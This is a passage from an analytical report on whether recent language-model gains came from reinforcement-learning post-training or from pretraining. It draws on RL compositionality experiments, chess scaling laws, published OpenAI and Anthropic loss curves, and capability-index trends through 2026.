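The model learned to combine operations only when the RL tasks required it. When Yuan and colleagues used RL only on single operations, the model became good at those but still failed to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but still failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, so developers should favour multi-step tasks over tasks that train one skill at a time.

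*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition. Even when the model could solve each problem separately, RL on chains of three to five algebra problems helped only if the model had already seen two-problem chains in SFT. A likely reason is that the RL tasks started at three problems, and a model that never completes a chain gets no reward to learn from. Yuan's group, by contrast, found that even simple combinations were enough to start with.

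Two other experiments make it harder to explain the gains as improved reliability alone. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each solution can be represented as a tree of smaller calculations. RL-trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and puzzles with tree shapes absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes stayed difficult. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules, and the researchers knew exactly what pretraining contained. After RL, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

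Simple arithmetic shows how these results can fit with those of Yue and colleagues. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 100,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is only 0.26%. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the model solves the problem on about a third of its attempts. The solution looks new even when the base model is given 256 attempts, although the base model already got each step right fairly often. On easier problems, where the base model often completes the whole solution, the same training would only make it more reliable. Yuan and colleagues similarly argue that the negative results in pass@k studies hold only for tasks on which the base model already does well.

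*Primitives and Paths* (2026), a review of this debate, argues that RL's achievements cannot all be explained by existing solutions becoming more likely. It cites experiments in which RL mostly helped models carry out methods they already knew, while poor planning still limited them on unfamiliar problems. Two base models with the same benchmark score can therefore respond very differently to RL, depending on which component skills they have.

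### Problems the model had never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose puzzles that their starting model could not solve at all. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots, and invented a programming syntax for it that could not have been in any pretraining text. In one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

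Ordinary GRPO failed here because every attempt scored zero. The researchers therefore began with partial credit, scoring each program by the fraction of tests it passed. That reward soon stopped helping, when fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. But a few programs now succeeded, so the researchers switched to a pass-or-fail score. The success rate barely changed for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

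This is the clearest case of RL producing an ability that sampling did not reveal. It depended on a grader that could recognise a partly correct program, which many tasks lack. The starting model had already been through post-training, so it was not a raw base model. In another part of the study, on simulations of bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and some new combinations of conditions, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

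Training for longer on more varied problems can also help. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, found that their RL-trained models beat the starting models over a wide range of k (the number of attempts per problem), including on tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a companion report from NVIDIA, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Yue's group used 2,000 problems in its training experiment.

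The NVIDIA team also worked to keep the model's answers varied. Like DeepSeek, it kept the model close to a reference copy that it periodically updated. Scores rose by 54.8% on logic puzzles but only 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on code.

ProRL started from a model that had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it shows what more RL can add to a reasoning model and is weaker evidence about how far RL can go beyond pretraining alone. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance sometimes got worse.

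Another approach, described in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies RL. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose above the base model's. Because the teacher supplied some of the reasoning, this resembles Yue's result on distillation more than it contradicts the result on RL.

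### The chess experiments

In their July 2026 study, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Jingyan Shen, Ang Li and colleagues trained models to play chess. This avoided two problems with ordinary language models: researchers rarely know what the pretraining text contained, and training many models from scratch costs too much.

The team pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They then used SFT to train the models to reason about chess puzzles before answering. For the SFT examples, a pretrained model generated several possible continuations of the game, and a program arranged these into a tree and added the correct solution. The models reason entirely in chess moves. For RL, the team used GRPO on puzzles, with a score of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

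The team ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL and summarised the results in a joint scaling law:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{RL} - \log_{10} C_{ref}\right)$$

R is pass@1 after RL, L is pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the model's pass rate when C_RL equals C_ref, and g gives the points it gains from each tenfold increase in C_RL. The law applies only before the gains from RL flatten out. The S-shaped law of Khatri and colleagues describes the flattening.

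Pretraining affects both terms. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and this relationship grew tighter as RL continued. The rank correlation rose in magnitude from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰, so RL did not erase the differences that pretraining had created. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL, with a correlation of 0.84 between g and the logarithm of T. For example, if one model gains 4 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute and another, pretrained on more games, gains 6, a hundredfold increase adds 4 points to the second model's lead.

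The best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL depended on the budget's size. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share that gave the highest pass@1 rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. At small budgets, the pretrained model was too weak to make good use of RL, but at larger ones extra pretraining helped less and RL became the better use of additional compute. For larger models, the fitted law puts the best RL share at about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million, at the budgets where each size first becomes the best choice. These simulations stop at 10²¹ FLOP, about one two-thousandth of K2-Horizon's pretraining compute, so they are a poor guide to the right share for a large language model.

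RL improved performance with 16 attempts (pass@16) for the 20-million-parameter model, but in larger models pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did.

The team compared the probability of each legal move before and after RL. If RL only sharpened the model's preferences, it would raise every probability to the same power and rescale the results. Likely moves would become more likely, but the ranking would stay the same. This pattern fitted only moderately well, because RL changed the probabilities much more in some positions than in others.

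On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, which sharpening alone cannot do. But it also strengthened wrong moves more often than on easy puzzles. Gains on some puzzles and losses on others help explain why pass@16 barely changed.

A move with a probability just under 5%, say 4%, would appear at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. But a puzzle that needed three such moves in a row would take around 15,600 attempts on average. The chess results therefore support both Yue's finding about coverage and Yuan's about combining steps. The models still had trouble looking more than five moves ahead, and RL mostly taught them to consider more alternatives at each point.

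The team then tested the main pattern on mathematics. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematical web text, and saved 14 versions during training. Each version went through the same SFT and then RL on about 25,000 maths problems. Lower pretraining loss again predicted better results after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. The test used only one model size, so it does not show that the best RL shares carry over to text.

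Chess is also a much simpler subject than language. The models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, every puzzle has one designated solution that a program can check exactly, and players don't need general knowledge. The pretraining loss measured prediction of chess moves, which is close to the skill that the puzzles test. A language model's loss averages over recipes, news and forum posts, so it may be a less reliable predictor of what RL will achieve in mathematics. We can't assume that the effects in large language models are the same size as in chess, but there is at least some evidence outside chess that pretraining changes how much a model gains from RL.

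### What post-training can reach at a given compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, approached the same relationship from public test results. They collected scores for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed, as a measure of what good post-training can achieve. For 10²⁴ FLOP, about half of K2-Horizon's pretraining compute, the estimates are:

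| Benchmark | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 82.8% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 56.3% |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 42.4% |

On four of the six tests, the attainable score for a given amount of compute hardly changed between model generations up to March 2025. It kept rising for mathematics and, to a lesser extent, for following instructions. In both areas, base models also score well below the attainable level. On MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, base models already score close to that level.

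This fits the idea that post-training adds little knowledge but a lot of skill in using it. But the evidence is observational. A company that can afford more pretraining may also be better at post-training, which would make compute look more important than it is. Better pretraining data, which a FLOP count does not measure, could also explain part of the rise in mathematics performance.

Base models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than smaller ones, but the score attainable after post-training rose much more steadily with compute. A base model's test score can therefore underestimate how well it could do after post-training.

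### Substitutes or complements

Two investments are complements if more of one raises the return on the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. Pretraining and RL compete for the same budget, but they can still be complements in this sense. In the chess law, the test is whether g, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, rises with the amount of pretraining:

$$\frac{\partial^2 R}{\partial \log C_{RL}\,\partial \log T} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial \log T} > 0$$

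The measured slope is positive, so pretraining and RL are complements for pass@1 over the range tested. For pass@16 in the larger models, RL adds too little to replace pretraining.

InstructGPT is the best example of post-training substituting for scale. A small amount of post-training improved raters' opinions of the model's answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did, because larger models did not automatically follow instructions better. The rise in maths scores at fixed pretraining compute also suggests some substitution, to the extent that post-training caused it.

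If Yue and colleagues are right, RL depends completely on pretraining, since it can only make the model reliable at what the base model already finds in many attempts. The work of Yuan, Sun and the NVIDIA team loosens that limit, but much of the dependence remains, because their models needed the component skills, a source of partial credit, or a starting model that could already reason. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* reaches the compatible mathematical conclusion that varied pretraining data builds hidden abilities that post-training can activate, and that RL keeps improving with more data as long as the tasks are not too hard for the model.

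The evidence favours the view that pretraining and RL are complements for reasoning, though nearly all the controlled experiments used small models. RL can add abilities in the practical sense that a model learns to solve problems it would almost never have solved before, but it does so by building on what the model can already partly do. Returns to RL should therefore fall sooner for a developer who keeps training the same base model than for one who also improves the base.

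## How much of the gain of 2023 to 2025 came after pretraining

Most controlled experiments on RL used small models, and until late 2026 the companies with the strongest models did not publish the figures needed to extend those results to their own models. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve. Their figures strongly support the claim that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to 2025 came mainly after pretraining, but the support is weaker for the industry as a whole.

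### The two loss curves

OpenAI measured 13 base models on the same set of held-out code from its own codebase, according to Cotra and Denain. The code is private, so models can't have picked it up from the public web. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI's curve runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model, and that Anthropic's runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased models of August, September and November 2026.

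Anthropic also used its own code, so we can't tell from the figures which company has the better base models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies use different data and different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The same model could have a loss of 0.7 on a codebase full of routine files and 0.9 on one full of unusual algorithms, because routine files are easier to predict.

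*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and still about 0.90 for o3, two years after GPT-4. The corresponding perplexities, or the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average uncertainty, are 2.69, 2.48 and 2.46. Cotra and Denain fitted an average fall in loss of 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, or between 0.07 and 0.09 in total. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08.

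Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, except that GPT-4.5 was larger. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 126.2 to 153.3 over the same period, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

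A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may have hidden some improvement. OpenAI adopted one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for it. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then covers more text and is harder to predict, so a loss of 0.904 per new token is equivalent to 0.904 × 0.95 = 0.859 per old token. Measured per old token, GPT-4o's loss would be 0.05 lower than GPT-4's, although the published figures differ by less than 0.01.

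Even so, this problem can't explain much of the rise in capability. Any hidden improvement came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose scores on Epoch AI's index differ by less than 3 points, and the much larger rise came afterwards. At most, GPT-4o had a better base than its loss suggests, and later RL produced larger gains because of it.

OpenAI may have improved its pretraining even if the loss stayed flat. GPT-4o launched at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, so the company had probably found a way to reach about the same loss with a model that was much cheaper to run. That would have helped the reasoning models, because long chains of thought are affordable only when each token is cheap.

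### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. The figures in the second and third columns below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. The last column shows Epoch AI's public scores for the same models. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the informal name of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

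| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

The two indexes agree to within about 2 points, so Anthropic's scoring of its competitor's models looks fair.

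On Anthropic's index, o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o at the same pretraining loss, and o3 added another 6.5, for a total gain of 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss and beat GPT-4o by 10 points, but o3 beat GPT-4.5 by 12. Those 10 points aren't all due to pretraining, because OpenAI had nine more months to improve its post-training before it released GPT-4.5. Anthropic's three Sonnets gained 10 points at nearly equal loss, with 3 points coming before the company added a reasoning mode and 7 when it did.

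These figures give a rough estimate of how much lower loss contributed to the gain between GPT-4 and o3. According to Epoch AI, the index rose from 118.6 to 125.8 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or about 0.9 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the rate was about 3.6 points. Loss fell by about 0.008 between GPT-4 and o3, which at these rates would account for 1 to 3 points, or up to 5 if rounding has made GPT-4's loss look lower than it was. The index rose by 21 points, so on this estimate at least three-quarters of the gain came from something other than lower loss. Both rates probably overstate the effect of pretraining, since post-training was improving at the same time.

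If the effects of the two stages add up, a model with GPT-4.5's loss and o3's later training should score 137 + 22 = 159. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, comes close to that combination. Mowshowitz puts its loss near GPT-4.5's, and it scored 158.7 on Epoch AI's index. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI had another year to improve its post-training after o3. But it suggests that GPT-4.5 disappointed people because it lacked reasoning training, and that its larger pretraining run was not wasted.

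Kaplan picked these examples to show that loss does not reflect the effect of RL, as part of an argument about using loss to limit AI development. A random selection of models might show a weaker contrast. The loss figures also cover only code. A base model could become much better at biology or Korean without much change in how well it predicts a software company's files, and that gain would look like an effect of post-training.

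### Did the reasoning models share a base?

The 22 points would measure only what happened after pretraining if OpenAI had built GPT-4o, o1 and o3 on the same base model. According to an unconfirmed report, OpenAI built every main model from o1 to GPT-5 on GPT-4o's base. The loss figures fit this report well, since o1's loss matches GPT-4o's to three decimal places and a little more pretraining could explain why o3's is 0.002 lower. But different networks can have the same loss, especially when a company is trying to reach a level of quality it has already achieved at lower cost.

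Estimates of training compute don't show whether GPT-5 was built on GPT-4o's base model. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inferred from its benchmark scores, and GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵, plausibly anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The difference could be RL on the old base, or GPT-5 could have had a new base of similar size. If GPT-5 did use the old base, as reported, OpenAI gained 21 points on Epoch AI's index between May 2024 and August 2025 without changing the base.

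DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 certainly share a base model. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. This gain is smaller than o1's 13.9-point lead over GPT-4o on the same index.

Several things could explain why OpenAI's gap is twice as large. OpenAI may have used more RL, or had o1 write longer answers. DeepSeek-V3 may have had better conventional post-training than GPT-4o, which would leave less for reasoning training to add. o1's base model may also have been better in ways that the loss on OpenAI's code didn't capture. The DeepSeek pair confirms that changing only the post-training can produce a large gain, but it doesn't confirm that post-training accounts for all of OpenAI's gain.

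### Mid-training, distillation and tools

A gain at equal loss can come from anything that happens between the loss measurement and the benchmark, such as mid-training. If a company measures loss before mid-training, all the benefit of mid-training counts as a gain after pretraining, even though the model is still learning to predict the next token. If it measures loss afterwards, the loss may still not reflect some of the benefit. For example, mathematical reasoning text may prepare a model for RL without making it much better at predicting ordinary software. One RL recipe worked on Qwen models and failed on Llama models, which suggests that this preparation can matter a lot.

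Distillation makes some gains from pretraining look like gains from post-training. When a smaller model imitates a larger one, its score rises while its pretraining loss stays the same, but much of the gain comes from the larger model's pretraining. SemiAnalysis claimed that Claude 3.5 Opus had helped to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei denied this, writing in a post that Epoch AI quotes that Anthropic had used no larger or more expensive model in training 3.5 Sonnet. His denial doesn't cover Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out later.

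If distillation were common, the figures would understate how much pretraining contributed. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of its earlier models. OpenAI could have used it to write training data for later models after withdrawing it from sale, but there is no public evidence of how much it did so.

Scores also depend on tools and other software around the model. This software includes the harness, which runs the model, passes it files and search results, and carries out its commands. Raschka credits pretraining with giving the model knowledge, post-training with letting it access that knowledge, and the harness with letting it apply the knowledge. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) warns against directly comparing competition maths scores obtained with and without tools.

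The gain after pretraining includes the gain from better harnesses as well as from post-training, and the published losses can measure only the total. The two sources are hard to separate in practice because a model usually needs RL to use a search engine or a command line well, and a developer can build that RL around the same harness it later sells.

### How much was longer answers

Much of the gain at equal loss came from letting models write out more reasoning before they answer. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the measured loss, so a company couldn't see the benefit in its loss figures even if it let the model reason first.

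Kaplan's comparison includes the October 2024 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two models Ord used to estimate the effect of longer answers. Their nearly equal losses make it more plausible that they shared a base model, as Ord assumed. By Ord's figures, longer answers account for 82% of the gain on the hardest MATH problems and 92% on mock competition problems. If those shares also held for the capability index, only about 1 of the 7 points between these models would remain at equal answer length. With the more even split that Ho and Berg found for the same pair, 3 or 4 points would remain. Both calculations are approximate, because the index covers many tasks and long chains of thought help more with some than with others.

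Longer answers are a weaker explanation for the gains of later models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 outperformed o3 on tasks including visual reasoning, programming and graduate-level science while writing 50% to 80% fewer output tokens. GPT-5 leads o3 by 3 points on Epoch AI's index, and the lead would presumably be larger at equal length, so longer answers can't be the source of this gain. Fewer tokens don't always mean less compute, since a larger model uses more compute per token. But if GPT-5 did use GPT-4o's base, each token should have taken about the same compute, and most of the improvement would be due to better training after pretraining.

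Under Ord's exchange rate, roughly ten times as much RL compute could produce savings of this size. The first reasoning models improved mostly by generating more tokens, and later ones also used each token more efficiently. Ord's 82% and 92% therefore describe one company's first move to reasoning models, not all the progress of 2025.

### When progress sped up

If post-training became the main source of progress, capabilities should have improved faster once developers began scaling it up. They did, although the timing fits less neatly than many summaries suggest. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best index score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, and the 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times.

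The best estimate for the date of the change was April 8, 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The whole 90% interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, also falls before that release. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the method required the two lines to meet. If scores jumped when the first reasoning models came out, the fitted line would have to start climbing earlier to reach the new level in time.

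In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI also fitted separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models, without requiring the lines to meet. These lines predicted later scores best on three of four measures: the capability index, METR's time horizon and a combined index of maths tests. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so a smoother speed-up is still possible.

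The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Developers have not focused their RL on such restricted conditions, which may be why progress did not speed up. This result is what one would expect if RL mainly improves the kinds of task it covers. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change would be difficult to detect.

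Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best other models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. These trends give another rough estimate of what reasoning contributed. The older trend was at about 123 when GPT-4 came out and reaches about 141 if extended to December 2025, when the reasoning trend reaches 155. If other progress would have continued at its old rate, reasoning models account for 14 of the 32 points gained, or a little under half.

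Some of the remaining 18 points came from better SFT and RLHF rather than pretraining, and the older trend covers a period in which OpenAI's loss barely moved, except with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also notes that RL, longer answers and greater inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other. We can't separate their effects by looking at a break in the trend. The three measures that sped up also depend heavily on mathematics and programming.

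### A more even split among open models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a better test, because outsiders can measure the base models themselves. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured the loss of each one's base model. Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers and used text newer than any model's training data. The regression predicts a model's capability index from its base model's loss and its release date:

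$$\text{ECI} = a + bL + ct$$

L is the base model's loss, t is the release date in years, and the regression estimates the constants a, b and c. The important one is c, the number of points models gain each year when the loss stays the same. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, so if two models have the same base-model loss and were released a year apart, the newer one should score about 7 points higher.

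The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total. About 6.9 of those points, or 52% (with an interval of 35% to 75%), came from something other than lower pretraining loss.

Loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in scores between models (R² = 0.90). Ivanov repeated the analysis with losses measured on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and the result hardly changed. This partly answers Ord's objection that, because recent models train on more code, a loss measured on code could exaggerate how much their pretraining has improved. The choice of text matters little for these open models, but OpenAI's training data may have changed in other ways.

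Nineteen models is a small sample, and restricting it to one company's models can change the estimate noticeably. Release date is also a proxy for everything that improved over time, including distillation from the strongest closed models, which open developers can use to gain points without doing the original RL. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to those closed models.

The 52% looks inconsistent with OpenAI's figures, which suggest that almost all of the gain came after pretraining. Some of the difference arises because all 19 models in the regression were already reasoning models, so it doesn't count the jump from ordinary to reasoning models. That jump was worth 6.6 points at DeepSeek and about twice that at OpenAI. The regression also runs to July 2026, beyond the period when OpenAI's loss was flat.

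The companies also started from different positions. OpenAI already had a base model as good as GPT-4's in 2023 and made only one large attempt to improve on it before 2026, so post-training was its main source of progress, at least if the term includes longer answers and mid-training. The three Sonnets suggest that the same was true of Anthropic for the eight months they span. Open developers were still catching up in pretraining, and their base models kept improving through 2025. For them, pretraining contributed about as much as everything else.

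## Pretraining improves quickly again (2026)

The claim that pretraining had stopped producing large gains fits OpenAI's loss figures until the end of 2025, but not those for 2026. Loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, and over the next nine months it fell several times as far as it had in the three years after GPT-4.

### The break in OpenAI's curve

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, with a break between them:

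$$L(t) = \begin{cases} a - b_1\,(t-\tau) & \text{if } t < \tau \\ a - b_2\,(t-\tau) & \text{if } t \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

Here t is a model's release date in years, τ is the date of the break, a is the loss at that date, and b₁ and b₂ are the yearly falls in loss before and after it. The break comes in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before it and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

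Thirteen models is a small sample for estimating four numbers. At least seven of them, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, came out before 2026, so the steep line is fitted to at most six. METR plots OpenAI's unreleased model but leaves it out of the fit, which is the cautious choice. Released models appear on the chart months after OpenAI trained them, while an unreleased one appears almost at once, so including it would make progress look faster than it was.

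The sevenfold figure also depends on the method. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the range at 4 to 10 times. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761 in November 2026, as 机器之心 reports. A straight line between them, which is a cruder comparison, falls by 0.067 a year, only three times the old rate. The results differ because OpenAI went back to cheaper base models with higher loss after GPT-4.5, and GPT-5.5 only returned to about GPT-4.5's level in April 2026. Some of the steep fall was therefore OpenAI catching up with its own earlier work, but the fall from 0.876 to 0.761 was new progress and took about seven months.

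Loss had fallen quickly once before, by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released at most fifteen months apart. The slower improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 may be what needs explaining.

Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to new mathematical results and expects further new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the company will reach 0.70 two and a half months after that model and 0.68 after four months. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki also thinks AI could contribute to a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, which could make loss fall faster.

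It is less clear what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. People linked the two only afterwards, and the links also depend on post-training, since GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different abilities.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss also fell in 2026, but the break in the trend is much harder to see. The figures below come from 机器之心's account of Kaplan's charts. Only the relative speeds can be compared with OpenAI's.

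| Claude model | Date in 2026 | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 it fell by at most about 0.03 a year, so improvement in the released models sped up modestly at best. Across the three unreleased models it fell by 0.052 a year, about two and a half times the 2023–2026 rate, but those models cover only three months. Techkoll reports that METR also finds the speed-up less clear at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept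 falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

The table allows a rough guess at how much of the recent gain came with lower loss. Fable 5.2 and the unreleased August model have almost the same loss, but Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher, presumably because Anthropic had more time to improve its post-training. The unreleased November model scores 10.5 points higher than the August one. If better post-training also accounts for 3.6 of those points, the other 7, or about two-thirds, came with the lower loss. One pair of models is weak evidence for this split, and the true share could be quite different. Still, two-thirds is much more than the share between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3, when at most a quarter of the gain came from lower loss.

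### Capability scores show no matching break

Techkoll reports that METR found no break in early 2026 in either Epoch AI's capability index or its own, though one might expect capability to speed up if pretraining suddenly improved seven times as fast. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress of that kind raises benchmark scores without changing loss, and OpenAI's models may have relied on the two kinds of progress in different proportions at different times. METR presents this as a hypothesis.

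The history of each company's scores fits this account reasonably well. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that each company's scores sped up once. OpenAI's began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL caused Anthropic's speed-up and that Anthropic began it later than OpenAI did, and doubts the popular explanation that AI agents were accelerating Anthropic's research.

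OpenAI's capability scores therefore began to rise faster while its loss was flat, and didn't speed up again when its loss began to fall. One explanation is that the gains from longer reasoning were shrinking by 2026 and better pretraining made up the difference. This would fit the view that RL was a one-time boost and that pretraining would take over again. Another is that loss on OpenAI's code exaggerates how much its base models improved in general. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

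### Larger runs or better methods

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's break is that the company fell behind on pretraining and then caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis that any other explanation has to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company also had compute it had not yet used for a large run. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for another large run, as outsiders estimate that one usually takes three to four months.

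How much larger would the runs have to be? Under the Chinchilla formula, with compute divided in the best way between parameters and text, the part of the loss above the floor E shrinks in proportion to

$$C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx C^{-0.178}$$

using the corrected constants. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its code, so the table tries three values and asks what increase in compute would take a model from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's if the methods stayed the same.

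| Assumed floor E | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4.5 | Implied training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 times | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.5 | 8 times | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.6 | 21 times | 5 × 10²⁷ |

The last column uses Chow's estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5. The numbers are only a rough guide, because the constants come from general web text. But two of the three rows need more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and Josh You of Epoch AI had not expected a run of even that size before 2027. Larger runs probably explain part of the fall, and better methods or better data explain the rest.

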